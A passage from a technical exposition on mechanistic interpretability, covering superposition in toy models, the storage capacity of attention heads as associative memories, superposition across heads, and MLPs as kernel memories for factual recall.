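In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath solved the loss exactly for the version without a bias and found another solution. When both features are important and often active, the model gives them nearly the same direction, with weights of about $1/\sqrt2$. It then returns the average of the two values for both features. The loss is again $p/3 - p^2/4$, so opposite directions give a lower loss when $p$ is below the same threshold of $4/7$. The true boundary is slightly different, because training can adjust the weights as well as choose between these fixed arrangements.

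### The phase diagram

If one feature matters less than the other, sharing pays only when features are rarer. Let the less important feature have importance $I$ relative to the other. Each feature contributes half the error of sharing, so sharing costs $(1+I)p^2/6$, and dropping the less important feature costs $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. The two are equal at

$$p = \frac{4I}{2+5I},$$

which is $4/7$ for equal importance and 0.16 for a feature one tenth as important.

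Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off by experiment. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature is active from 1 to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting map has three regions, in which the second feature is absent, occupies the dimension alone, or shares it with the first. A map calculated from the formulas for the three arrangements has the same regions. They call the boundary between regions a phase change because the loss curves of two arrangements cross as sparsity increases, and the best arrangement switches abruptly. McGrath's exact solution also contains a zone where the best weights change smoothly, which explains a blurred patch where the three regions meet.

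Shi and colleagues describe a quadratic variant of the model in which the condition for sharing dimensions depends only on kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value divided by the square of its average square. Features can share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability $p$, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of $1/p$, so it meets the condition if it is active less than a third of the time. This threshold differs from $4/7$ because the loss and the distribution of values differ, but in both cases rarity favours sharing.

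### Fractions of a dimension

With more features there are many more ways to share. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions and measured how much of a dimension each feature received:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert a_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j \langle \hat a_i, a_j\rangle^2},$$

where $\hat a_i$ is $a_i$ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the model represents the feature. The denominator adds up how much all features, including $i$ itself, project onto its direction. A feature at right angles to all others has $D_i = 1$. In an opposite pair, each feature has $D_i = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$. In a triangle, each feature has an overlap of −1/2 with the two others, so $D_i = 1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = 2/3$. The values of $D_i$ over all features can never add up to more than $d$.

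One might expect $D_i$ to decline smoothly as features become sparser. Instead, the values clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Opposite pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. The resemblance arises because, if all represented features have length 1 and the bias is zero, only the interference term can vary, and minimising it means spreading points over a sphere.

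A 30-dimensional model divides its space into small subspaces at right angles to each other, and the features in each one form a pair, a triangle or another small shape. Features in different subspaces don't interfere, so for each feature, only the few others in its own subspace can disturb it. During training, the loss dropped suddenly when individual features jumped from one value of $D_i$ to another.

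If features differ, the shapes they form deform and eventually give way to different ones. In a pentagon where each feature was active 5 per cent of the time, making one feature rarer let the others move towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution changed to two pairs of opposite features and left the rare feature out.

### Correlated features and limited data

Real features are seldom independent. To imitate this, Elhage and colleagues linked some features so that they were always active together, and others so that they were never active together. Features that were active together ended up at right angles where there was room. In a model with two groups of ten linked features and ten dimensions, each group formed a nearly orthogonal set, so the overlaps fell between groups. Where there was less room, linked features ended up in neighbouring directions,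 and in the tightest cases they merged into a single direction that represented their sum. Features that were never active together ended up in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes their interference.

The geometry of a trained model thus depends on which features occur together, a dependence that random directions don't capture. Features that occur together do not always have well-separated directions, though. Shi and colleagues describe models in which related features help to reconstruct one another. When these models have a tight bottleneck or a penalty on large weights, their features form clusters and circles similar to some that researchers have found in language models.

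The toy experiments also use an unlimited supply of synthetic examples. With a limited training set, a network can memorise individual examples, and these compete with general features for space. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) followed a small network as it learned addition modulo 53. Such networks can fit their training examples long before they suddenly start to solve new ones. When the network started to solve new examples, the estimated number of features in use fell sharply. Bereska and colleagues interpret this as a switch from many overlapping features that store individual answers to a compact general method, although we can't tell from the count alone what the earlier features stood for.

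### Many features in a wide layer

The regular shapes come from models in which only a few features interfere at a time. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow models, the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished them. Features in the first group had directions of similar length, while those in the second had directions of almost zero length. As the width increased, more features joined the first group until the model represented all of them. At every width tested, the model represented more features than it had dimensions.

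The width at which the last features join, $d^*$, follows

$$d^* \sim k\,\log\frac mk ,$$

where $k$ is the average number of active features. For 50 active features out of 10,000 the right-hand side is about 265, up to a constant factor. A comparison of two costs explains the formula. A feature that the model leaves out costs the same at any width. A feature that it represents suffers interference from the others, and this cost falls in proportion to $1/d$. In a narrow layer, leaving some features out protects the rest. When features differ in frequency, the most frequent ones enter first and the full set needs a wider layer.

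The formula has the same form as the compressed-sensing bound on recovery with a non-linear decoder, but Guo and colleagues derived it from average error. They treated interference as random noise with the smallest variance that the overlaps allow. This approximation predicted the loss and the number of represented features well without using shapes such as pentagons or tetrahedra. So for a layer with thousands of features, near-random directions are probably a better first picture than small regular shapes.

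### Average error and guaranteed recovery

The toy model puts features in superposition only when it has a ReLU, but the ReLU barely affects the worst-case bound of Garg and colleagues. These findings are compatible because the toy model minimises average error, while the bound concerns recovery in every case.

A bias and a ReLU cannot separate texts with a feature from texts without it if their readings overlap in the worst case, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two readings. If the output after the ReLU is positive for every text with the feature and zero for every text without it, the readings before the ReLU must already have been higher for the first group. A suitable threshold on the plain inner product would therefore have separated the texts equally well.

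In the one-dimensional example, two equally active features cancel to give $h = 0$, the same value as when both are absent. No decoder can tell these cases apart, so recovery cannot be guaranteed if both features may be active together. This failure adds little to the average loss, because at $p = 0.05$ both features are active in only one input in 400. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) proves that a suitable bias lets the model identify exactly which features are active, under one set of conditions for random inputs and another for worst-case inputs.

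The choice of measure also affects what a linear probe appears to find. Shi and colleagues analyse the opposite-directions code for features that are either on or off. The ReLU reading explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or 95 per cent at $p = 0.05$. The best linear reading explains exactly half, however rare the features become, so a low score for a linear probe need not mean that a feature is absent. The same linear reading can rank texts almost perfectly even though it measures the feature's value badly. Its AUC is $1 - p(1-p)/2$, about 0.98 at $p = 0.05$, because AUC depends only on the ranking and the only failures here are ties.

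### From the toy model to trained networks

Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to show superposition and a mixture of single-feature and polysemantic neurons. They reproduced this mixture by adding a ReLU to the compressed layer, which gives it a privileged basis. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the features were active at least half the time. When features were active less than about 8 per cent of the time, every neuron was polysemantic. Between these levels, the model contained both kinds. The extra ReLU is a weakness of this setup, because it does not help the model copy features and the model bypasses it where possible. They therefore also trained networks to compute absolute values, a task that requires the non-linearity.

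They were much less confident about the geometry, which they said seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably in part a peculiarity of the toy model. Others' results support that caution. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, replicated the phase diagrams and found that they looked quite different with other activation functions. Shi and colleagues report that features in the quadratic variant can form one large block instead of the small shapes found in the ReLU model.

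The decoder is unrealistic too. It has a separate ReLU for every feature, whereas a transformer MLP with 512 neurons takes only 512 readings of the stream, however many features the stream contains. An attention head has no ReLU after its reading to remove interference. A real network also doesn't need to reconstruct every feature, because it is trained only to predict the next token.

Testing the theory in a real network requires a measure of superposition that works without a list of the true features. Bereska and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a layer's activations and calculated each dictionary entry's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs. From these shares they computed an effective number of features and divided it by the number of neurons $N$:

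$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \psi = \frac FN .$$

Four entries with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one entry has 97 per cent of the activation and three others have 1 per cent each, $F$ is about 1.2. They interpret $F$ as the number of neurons the layer would need to avoid interference, so $\psi$ above 1 indicates superposition. In 100 toy models with 20 features and five dimensions, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights.

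Results from two applications fit the toy model's account of sparsity. In small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, $\psi$ never rose above 1. When the experimenters reduced these networks to fewer dimensions than they had effective features, performance declined and then collapsed. Such tasks use much the same features on every input, which is probably why sharing dimensions did not help. In an early MLP of Pythia-70M, a small language model trained on varied text, $\psi$ was far above 1. The paper reports 5,600 effective features for that layer in its text but 10,000 in a figure caption, or about 11 and 20 per neuron.

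Training a network to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its input does not always reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that it would force the network to give up superposition, because such changes did over three times as much damage to their toy model once superposition formed. In image classifiers, Bereska and colleagues found that this kind of training roughly doubled the effective number of features in some two-class tasks and cut it by up to 60 per cent in ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them.

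Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings. It does not give an absolute count of features, since a larger dictionary can split one feature into several, and with a weak sparsity penalty the count kept growing with the dictionary. Interference also depends on how many features are active together, which the formula does not capture because it uses only each entry's long-run share of activation.

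## How much can the attention part of the layer store?

Superposition also occurs in weights. The toy models pack many features into one activation vector, but a language model also has to store associations between tokens, such as "France" making "Paris" more likely. An attention head stores these associations in the product of its output and value matrices, $W = W_O W_V$, which determines what the head copies.

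### The value-output matrix as an associative memory

An associative memory is a matrix that returns a stored value vector when it is multiplied by the matching key vector. Suppose a head should send each of $N$ tokens $x$ to its own answer $f(x)$. Let the key $e_x$ be the embedding of $x$, and let the value $u_y$ be the row of the unembedding matrix that scores answer $y$. The simplest memory adds up one small matrix per association:

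$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top .$$

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) analyses this sum for keys and values that are random vectors of length 1. The sum is a matrix that training can reach easily, because one step of gradient descent on a loss that decreases as right answers score higher produces it exactly.

If the head attends fully to $x$, answer $y$ receives the score

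$$u_y^\top W e_x = \sum_z \langle u_y, u_{f(z)}\rangle\,\langle e_z, e_x\rangle .$$

The overlap of two random unit vectors averages zero and has variance $1/d$. For the right answer, $y = f(x)$, the term $z = x$ equals 1. Each of the other $N-1$ terms is a product of two overlaps, so its variance is $1/d^2$. The right answer's score is therefore about 1, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt N/d$.

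For a wrong answer, no term equals 1, but two terms contain only one overlap instead of two. The term $z = x$ leaves the overlap between the wrong value and the right one, and the term for the key that really belongs to $y$ leaves the overlap between that key and $e_x$. Each has variance $1/d$. The wrong answer therefore scores about 0, with a spread of

$$\sqrt{\frac2d + \frac N{d^2}} .$$

With $d = 512$ and $N = 2{,}000$, the wrong answers' scores have a spread of about 0.11, and the right answer's score has a spread of about 0.09. By the normal approximation, the highest of the 1,999 wrong answers to a typical input scores about 0.37, which leaves a decoding margin of about 0.6. The difference between a right score and a wrong one averages 1 and has a spread of 0.14, so an error requires the difference to fall seven standard deviations below its mean. This is very unlikely even across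 four million pairs, so a 512-dimensional space can hold more than 2,000 associations.

The noise here comes from associations stored in the weights, even when only one key is present. If the head splits its attention equally between two tokens, each token's answer scores about 0.5, but the spread of the wrong answers' scores falls only to about 0.08.

### The limit on capacity

Nichani and colleagues proved that a full $d\times d$ matrix can store about $d^2$ associations, up to logarithmic factors. The logarithm appears because the right answer must score higher than every wrong one. When $N$ is much larger than $d$, the wrong scores have a spread of about $\sqrt N/d$, and the highest of $N$ wrong scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ times that spread. In the plain sum, the right scores vary as much as the wrong ones, so the lowest right score falls below 1 by as much as the highest wrong score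 rises above 0. Retrieval therefore needs $d^2 > 8N\ln N$, instead of the $d^2 > 2N\ln N$ it would need if every right score were exactly 1.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that the plain sum works when the constant is above 8. For any constant above 2, they built a matrix that stores most associations as a plain sum and reserves a few coordinates for correcting the errors. Below 2, no matrix can retrieve every association. At $d = 512$, these thresholds give about 4,000 associations for the plain sum and 13,800 for the best matrix. Both figures are calculated from limits for large $d$, and a correction conjectured by Barnfield and colleagues would raise the second to about 20,000.

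Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) examined how trained matrices outperform the plain sum in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*. Training raises each right score just above the highest competing score, so it wastes little capacity on making scores higher than necessary. At the sizes they tested, trained matrices stored somewhat more than the large-$d$ limit predicts.

A real head can store less than a full matrix because $W_V$ first compresses the vector to $d_h$ numbers, which limits the rank $r$ of $W$ to at most $d_h$. Nichani and colleagues showed that such a matrix can still store close to $rd$ associations, again up to logarithmic factors. Projecting the keys onto $r$ random dimensions, and rescaling so that right answers still score 1, raises the variance of each key overlap from $1/d$ to $1/r$. The noise term $N/d^2$ becomes $N/(rd)$, which is small when $N$ is well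 below $rd$. A head that writes into a small subspace can therefore store many more associations than the subspace has dimensions, because the answers only have to be distinguishable there, not orthogonal.

Giorlandino and colleagues calculated that the limit on $N\ln N/d^2$ is about 0.31 for rank $d/4$, 0.46 for rank $d/2$ and 0.50 for full rank. At $d = 512$, a head with 128 dimensions could therefore hold about 8,900 associations, or 70 for each of its dimensions. Reducing the rank from 512 to 256 removes a quarter of the matrix's free parameters but only about 7 per cent of its capacity. They proved that matrices of these ranks can reach the limits. For the lower ranks, their proof that no matrix can exceed the limits covers only a simplified problem where each input has its own set of competing answers.

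A head also doesn't need perfect retrieval if later components refine its output. Barnfield and colleagues derived how many associations fit if the right answer only has to rank near the top. For the top 1 per cent, their formula gives about 32,000 associations at $d = 512$, and the share of failures approaches zero as $d$ grows.

### Distinct answers and random embeddings

The quadratic capacity depends on $f$ being injective, meaning that no two inputs share an answer. Suppose instead that the 2,000 keys have only two answers, with 1,000 keys for each. The wrong answer's score then contains 1,000 terms with a single overlap. Its spread is about $\sqrt{1000/512} \approx 1.4$, which is larger than the right answer's expected score of 1.

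A better matrix helps only a little. The choice between two answers depends on the difference of their scores, $(u_1-u_2)^\top W e_x$, which for any $W$ is the inner product of $e_x$ with one fixed vector. A single vector can assign arbitrary labels to only about $2d$ random points, or 1,024 here. This limit applies to arbitrary labels. If the two classes already differ along a direction in the embeddings, one vector can separate any number of tokens. An MLP can store arbitrary many-to-one maps without this loss of capacity.

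The capacity also depends on letting embeddings overlap. One-hot embeddings give every token its own axis, so $d$ dimensions hold only $d$ tokens and $N$ cannot exceed $d$. Random embeddings allow far more keys but overlap slightly, the same tradeoff that lets a space hold more features than dimensions. Nichani and colleagues keep the embeddings random and fixed because a real model also uses them for many other purposes. They leave open whether other embeddings would store more.

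### Facts with a subject and a relation

Recalling most facts requires both a subject and a relation. The subject "France" could lead to a city or a president, so the model also needs a relation such as "capital" to determine the answer. Nichani and colleagues built a synthetic task with this structure. Each prompt contains one of $S$ subjects and one of $R$ relations, placed at random positions among irrelevant tokens, and finishes with an end marker. The model has to predict the answer for that subject and relation. No two relations share an answer, and each relation has at most $D$ possible answers.

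They proved that a single attention layer without an MLP can answer every prompt correctly if, up to logarithmic factors,

$$d \ge \max(R, D) \qquad\text{and}\qquad H d_h \ge S + R ,$$

where $H$ is the number of heads. The construction works as follows:

- The model assigns each head a set of about $d_h$ subject and relation tokens. The head's query and key matrices give these tokens high scores from the end marker and give the irrelevant tokens low ones. If none of a head's tokens is in the prompt, the head attends to the end marker itself, which its value matrix maps to zero.
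- The value-output matrix maps each token to the sum of all answers compatible with it. "France" raises every answer about France, and "capital" raises every capital.
- When separate heads read the two tokens, "Paris" receives a contribution from both and scores about 2. Other capitals and other French answers score about 1, and everything else about 0.

The two conditions follow from this design. The heads together have to cover all $S + R$ tokens, and $d$ has to be large enough for a sum of up to $R$ or $D$ answer vectors to be readable. With 1,000 subjects, 50 relations and 50 possible answers per relation, the layer stores 50,000 facts by keeping a list of 50 answers for each subject. It uses the relation's list of possible answers to select from the subject's list. The number of parameters is close to the theoretical minimum when $D$ is no larger than $R$. If every subject had a different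 capital, $D$ would equal $S$, and $d$ would have to grow with the number of subjects.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist. Nichani and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers that had an MLP as well as attention, and found that the number of facts stored with at least 99 per cent accuracy grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

Selecting tokens also uses capacity. In the construction, the query-key matrix of one head can pick out at most $d$ tokens, up to logarithmic factors. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing the relations between tokens among several small heads can reduce interference in this selection, provided the heads are not too small.

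### Answering from the relation alone

Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified layer, with one head, no softmax and orthogonal embeddings, learns relations before subjects when subjects far outnumber relations. The weights for relation tokens grow first while those for subjects stay near zero, so the model at first ignores the subject. Given a prompt for the capital of France, it spreads its probability over all capitals, in proportion to how often each is the answer. They call this a hallucination stage because the output is plausible but usually wrong.

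This is probably because each relation occurs more often than each subject. With 1,000 subjects and 50 relations, a given relation appears in one prompt in 50 and a given subject in one in 1,000, so training updates the weights for a relation 20 times as often as those for a subject.

In an experiment with 16 subjects, four relations and eight answers per relation, the loss fell to a plateau at $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, the loss from guessing among a relation's eight answers, and later dropped to zero. The theorem requires at least 128 subjects for these settings, so the plateau also appears well outside the proved range. It appeared with a softmax head and random embeddings too.

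### Superposition across heads

The construction gives each head its own tokens. Training may instead spread one behaviour over several heads and mix several behaviours in each. An invented example uses the phrases "keep in mind", "keep at bay" and "keep to yourself". Suppose one head adds 1 to the score of "mind", −1 to "bay" and 0.6 to "yourself" whenever it attends to "keep", and a second head adds −1, 1 and 0.6. Only the first head attends to "keep" from "in", so "mind" scores highest. Only the second does from "at", so "bay" scores highest. Both attend to "keep" from "to", so their contributions to "mind" and "bay" cancel, and "yourself" scores highest with 1.2. The two heads therefore produce three behaviours, the third by acting together.

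Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) described small one-layer transformers trained on phrases of this kind. When the data contained more incompatible phrases than the model had heads, the model used at least two heads for each phrase. According to *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), the researchers later concluded that this was not quite superposition across heads.

A cleaner case followed in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The researchers generated data with five attention units, each consisting of a pattern $A_i$, which determines where to look, and a value-output matrix $W_i$, which determines what to move. They then trained a $2\times5$ mixing matrix $M$ to compress both the patterns and the value-output matrices into two heads. Multiplying out the two heads gives the output

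$$\sum_{i,l} (M^\top M)_{il}\; A_i\,X\,W_l^\top ,$$

where each row of $X$ is the vector at one token; the model then applies a ReLU. The matrix $M^\top M$ has the same role as $W^\top W$ in the toy model of features. Its diagonal entries make each unit work, and each off-diagonal entry makes one unit's pattern carry another unit's content. After training, the five columns of $M$ had a geometry much like that of features in the earlier toy model. Superposition appeared when the value-output matrices were sparse and usually not when they were dense, probably because a sparse matrix seldom finds anything to move when it is paired with the wrong pattern. The experiment leaves out one difficulty of a real layer, since the model received the five patterns ready-made and did not have to compute them from queries and keys.

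A one-layer attention model that computes its own attention patterns can behave similarly. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), models had to solve two regression tasks from examples in the prompt. When a model had four heads, a separate pair handled each task, but when it had only three, all of them contributed to both tasks.

### Evidence from language models

The evidence from language models is mostly indirect. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a feature for text inside a question that starts with "Which". Three heads each accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in its activation, and together they moved information from the word "Which" to later tokens.

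In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such units systematically. Their method, Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads and trains them to reproduce the layer's output. Each small head reads one direction at the attended token and writes one direction. For a layer of Pythia-160M with 12 heads, they trained about 6,000 small heads, of which only 64 were active at each token. One small head predicts "you" by finding an earlier place where "you" followed the current word. Two of the original heads contribute to it almost equally.

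He and colleagues give two estimates of how many learned units are spread across several heads. In the main text, they put it at about 25 per cent. In the appendix, they count how many original heads it takes to account for 90 per cent of a unit and find that about half of the units need more than one, with a quarter needing two and another quarter needing three or more. Both estimates depend on a decomposition that forces every unit to write along one direction.

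Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tested for superposition across heads by comparing two decompositions of attention layers in an 18-layer transformer. One let each feature use any weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns, while the other restricted each feature to a single head. For the same error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features more often linked unrelated tokens. The researchers called this a moderate reason to believe in superposition across heads.

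A head with several unrelated behaviours is weaker evidence of superposition than an MLP neuron with several, according to *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). A neuron writes along one direction, so later components need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head writes into a subspace with many dimensions and can put each behaviour in a different part of it. *HeadVis* describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, that links the two halves of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words and compares line breaks. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so this head may not involve superposition.

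Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example of superposition across heads in a real language model. They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. In October, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reported a decomposition of model weights into parts that usually span several heads. It traced several behaviours across heads, including attention to the previous token. This is further evidence that computation is spread across heads, but a part can span several heads without meeting Luger and colleagues' criterion.

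### Reading a single head's attention pattern

When heads share behaviours, the attention pattern of one head can be misleading. In the "keep" example, the first head attends to "keep" from "to" and raises the logit for "mind". Someone who looked only at this head might conclude that the model expects "keep that to mind", but the second head cancels that contribution. Removing the first head would disturb the predictions of both "mind" and "yourself", so it would not isolate one behaviour either.

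A safer method measures a connection across all heads. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, calculate how much a feature at one token contributes to a feature at a later token through each head $h$:

$$z_s\, z_t\,\big(a_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, a_s\big)\, A^h_{ts} ,$$

where $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the two features' values and $a_s$ and $a_t$ their representation directions. A large share of attention contributes nothing if the value-output matrix does not carry the feature in question. To explain why a head attends where it does, they also split its score before the softmax into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token.

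They tested this on a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". They took the 3 to 10 per cent of heads that contributed most to the connection between the two places and removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from those heads' keys. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead. They think they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to change fewer than half as many. A one-layer model has no later heads to compensate, but its heads can still share a behaviour within the layer.

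## What does the MLP add?

An attention head's memory is a single matrix that compares keys through their inner products, so any overlap between two keys carries over in full to the scores of wrong answers. The MLP has a non-linearity between its two matrices, which can shrink small overlaps before they reach the output. Its number of neurons, $n$, can also grow while $d$ stays fixed.

### Raising overlaps to a power

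A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Suppose a memory compares keys by a power of their inner product instead of the inner product itself. For the key $e_x$ it then returns

$$\sum_z u_{f(z)}\,\langle e_z, e_x\rangle^k .$$

The matching key has an overlap of 1, which stays 1 when raised to any power. An overlap of 0.1 with another key becomes 0.01 under a quadratic kernel ($k=2$) and 0.001 under a cubic one. Random keys at $d = 512$ typically overlap by 0.044, which a quadratic kernel reduces to 0.002.

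Nichani and colleagues showed how an MLP can approximate this formula. They give each neuron random input weights. To set the neuron's output weights, they multiply each stored fact's answer vector by a polynomial of the input the neuron receives from that fact's key, then add up the results. A single neuron's output is mostly noise, but the average over many neurons approaches the formula's value.

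The number of neurons limits the accuracy. With $n$ neurons, the estimated similarity of two unrelated keys has a random error of about $1/\sqrt n$. Under a quadratic kernel the true similarity is only about $1/d$, so the random error dominates until $n$ reaches about $d^2$. Up to that point, the MLP behaves like a linear memory whose keys have $n$ dimensions instead of $d$. The noise from $F$ stored facts falls from $\sqrt{F/d^2}$ to

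$$\sqrt{\frac{F}{nd}} .$$

For 2,000 facts at $d = 512$, this is a fall from 0.087 to 0.044 if the MLP has 2,048 neurons.

Nichani and colleagues proved that an MLP can store $nd$ associations, up to logarithmic factors. It has $2nd$ parameters, so it stores no more per parameter than the linear memory, which holds about $d^2$ associations in $d^2$ parameters. The MLP's advantage is that adding neurons raises its capacity without widening the residual stream. When Nichani and colleagues trained both kinds of memory, the largest set of associations that each could learn with 99 per cent accuracy grew in line with the theory.

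### Trading attention parameters for MLP parameters

In the attention-only solution to the factual recall task, the width $d$ must be at least the number of possible answers per relation, which is about 1,000 for the capitals of 1,000 countries.

With an MLP, the heads only have to select the subject and the relation and copy both embeddings unchanged to the end marker. The MLP receives their sum, $e_s + e_r$, and treats it as one key. Nichani and colleagues proved that such a layer can answer every prompt if, up to logarithmic factors,

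$$H d_h \ge S + R, \qquad nd \ge SR, \qquad n \ge C,$$

where $C$ is the largest number of subject-relation pairs that share an answer. The width $d$ has to grow only logarithmically. With 1,000 subjects, 50 relations and a different answer for every pair, a model with $d = 128$ would need about 400 neurons, if we ignore the logarithms.

The non-linearity lets the MLP respond to a specific combination of subject and relation. A matrix alone cannot do this, because it maps $e_s + e_r$ to the sum of one vector for the subject and another for the relation. The keys for "France, capital" and "France, president" share the subject, so their overlap is half of each key's overlap with itself. A quadratic kernel reduces this ratio to a quarter, and a tenth-power kernel reduces it to about a thousandth. This is probably why the theorem assumes that the activation function is a polynomial of sufficiently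 high degree.

A layer can therefore store its facts in the value-output matrices or in the MLP. To test the trade-off, Nichani and colleagues trained models of many shapes on 1,024 facts. Models with fewer MLP parameters stayed near full accuracy if they had more attention parameters, and vice versa. But however large the MLP was, the heads still needed enough parameters to find the subject and relation among the irrelevant tokens.

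### The MLP as a kernel memory

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, connect this picture to MLPs in general. A Hebbian memory is the plain sum of key-value products from the previous section. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of the $n$ neuron activations for an input $x$, so that $\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(x)$. Take $F$ stored inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i = \text{MLP}(x_i)$, and define

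$$\hat\Sigma = \frac1F\sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top, \qquad K(x,z) = \phi(x)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z).$$

Then, for every input $z$,

$$\text{MLP}(z) = \frac1F\sum_i y_i\,K(x_i, z).$$

Substituting $y_i = W_{\text{out}}\phi(x_i)$ proves this, because the sum becomes $W_{\text{out}}\hat\Sigma\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z)$, which is the MLP's output. So the output is always a mixture of the stored outputs, each weighted by how similar the input is to the matching stored input. The matrix $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects for groups of neurons that respond alike.

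The identity holds for any MLP whose $\hat\Sigma$ is invertible, including an untrained one, so it is not evidence that a particular MLP stores facts. It is useful because it reduces designing a fact-storing MLP to choosing a kernel.

Garcia and colleagues choose the quadratic kernel and build it from a gated MLP, the type used in many current language models. Each neuron in a gated MLP computes two numbers from its input and multiplies them. In their version, the neuron's activation is $(a\cdot x)(g\cdot x)$, where $a$ and $g$ are random vectors, and only the output weights depend on the facts. For two inputs $x$ and $z$, the average of $(a\cdot x)(a\cdot z)$ over random $a$ is $\langle x,z\rangle$, and the same is true for $g$. Because $a$ and $g$ are independent, the product of the neuron's activations on $x$ and $z$ averages to $\langle x,z\rangle^2$.

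### Signal and interference in the decoding margin

Let $u_i$ be the answer vector for fact $i$. The decoding margin of fact $i$ against a wrong answer $j$ splits into two parts:

$$\gamma_{ij} = \underbrace{\langle u_i-u_j,\,u_i\rangle\, K(e_i,e_i)}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{t\neq i}\langle u_i-u_j,\,u_t\rangle\, K(e_t,e_i)}_{\text{interference}} .$$

The signal is close to 1 if the answers barely overlap. Each interference term multiplies an overlap between answers, about $1/\sqrt d$, by a similarity between keys, about $1/\sqrt n$. With random signs, $F$ such terms add up to about $\sqrt{F/(nd)}$. The smallest margin has to survive the worst of all comparisons between facts and wrong answers, which adds a logarithm:

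$$\gamma_{\min} \;\ge\; 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{nd}} ,$$

where $C$ is a constant. For 2,048 facts at $d = 128$, the square root is 0.98 with 128 neurons and 0.49 with 512. Garcia and colleagues compared the bound with the margins of the MLPs they built, and it explained at least 97 per cent of the variation. They also proved that no kernel with $n$ neurons and similar scaling can do substantially better when keys and answers are spread evenly.

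For the margin to stay positive, $nd$ has to grow as $F\log F$. This is the slowest growth possible, by a counting argument. There are $F^F$ ways to assign one of $F$ answers to each of $F$ keys. A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ settings, so it has a setting for every assignment only if $P$ is at least $F\log_2 F/b$.

The guarantee improves on that of Nichani and colleagues by a factor of $\log^{11}F$. This factor exceeds a billion for 1,000 facts, so a bound stated "up to logarithmic factors" can omit a very large term. The measured difference is far smaller. To store the same facts, the older construction needs 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the best variant of the new one. That variant fits the neurons' input weights to the data by least squares instead of drawing them at random, and it still needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP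 trained by gradient descent.

### Clustered embeddings

These bounds assume that embeddings point evenly in all directions, which those of real language models do not. Garcia and colleagues extend the bound with four measures:

- **Key crowding** is high if a query activates many unrelated facts.
- **Value crowding** is high if the answers resemble one another.
- **Alignment** is high if the facts a query wrongly activates are also those whose answers are easiest to confuse.
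- **Signal strength** is the size of the correct contribution.

The number of parameters the MLP needs becomes proportional to $\rho^2 F\log F$, where $\rho$ is the product of key crowding, value crowding and alignment, divided by signal strength. If clustering doubles both key crowding and value crowding, the MLP needs 16 times as many parameters. In tests that pushed keys, answers or both towards a shared direction, the margin fell as the formula predicts. Rescaling the neuron activations to give correlated neurons less weight reduced key crowding.

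Garcia and colleagues also took 500,000 input-output pairs from an MLP in the middle of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and used samples of them as keys and answers. The number of parameters needed still grew as $F\log F$ for up to 16,384 pairs. This shows that the construction can work with realistic embeddings, but not whether Qwen's own MLP uses the same kernel.

### Noisy queries from attention

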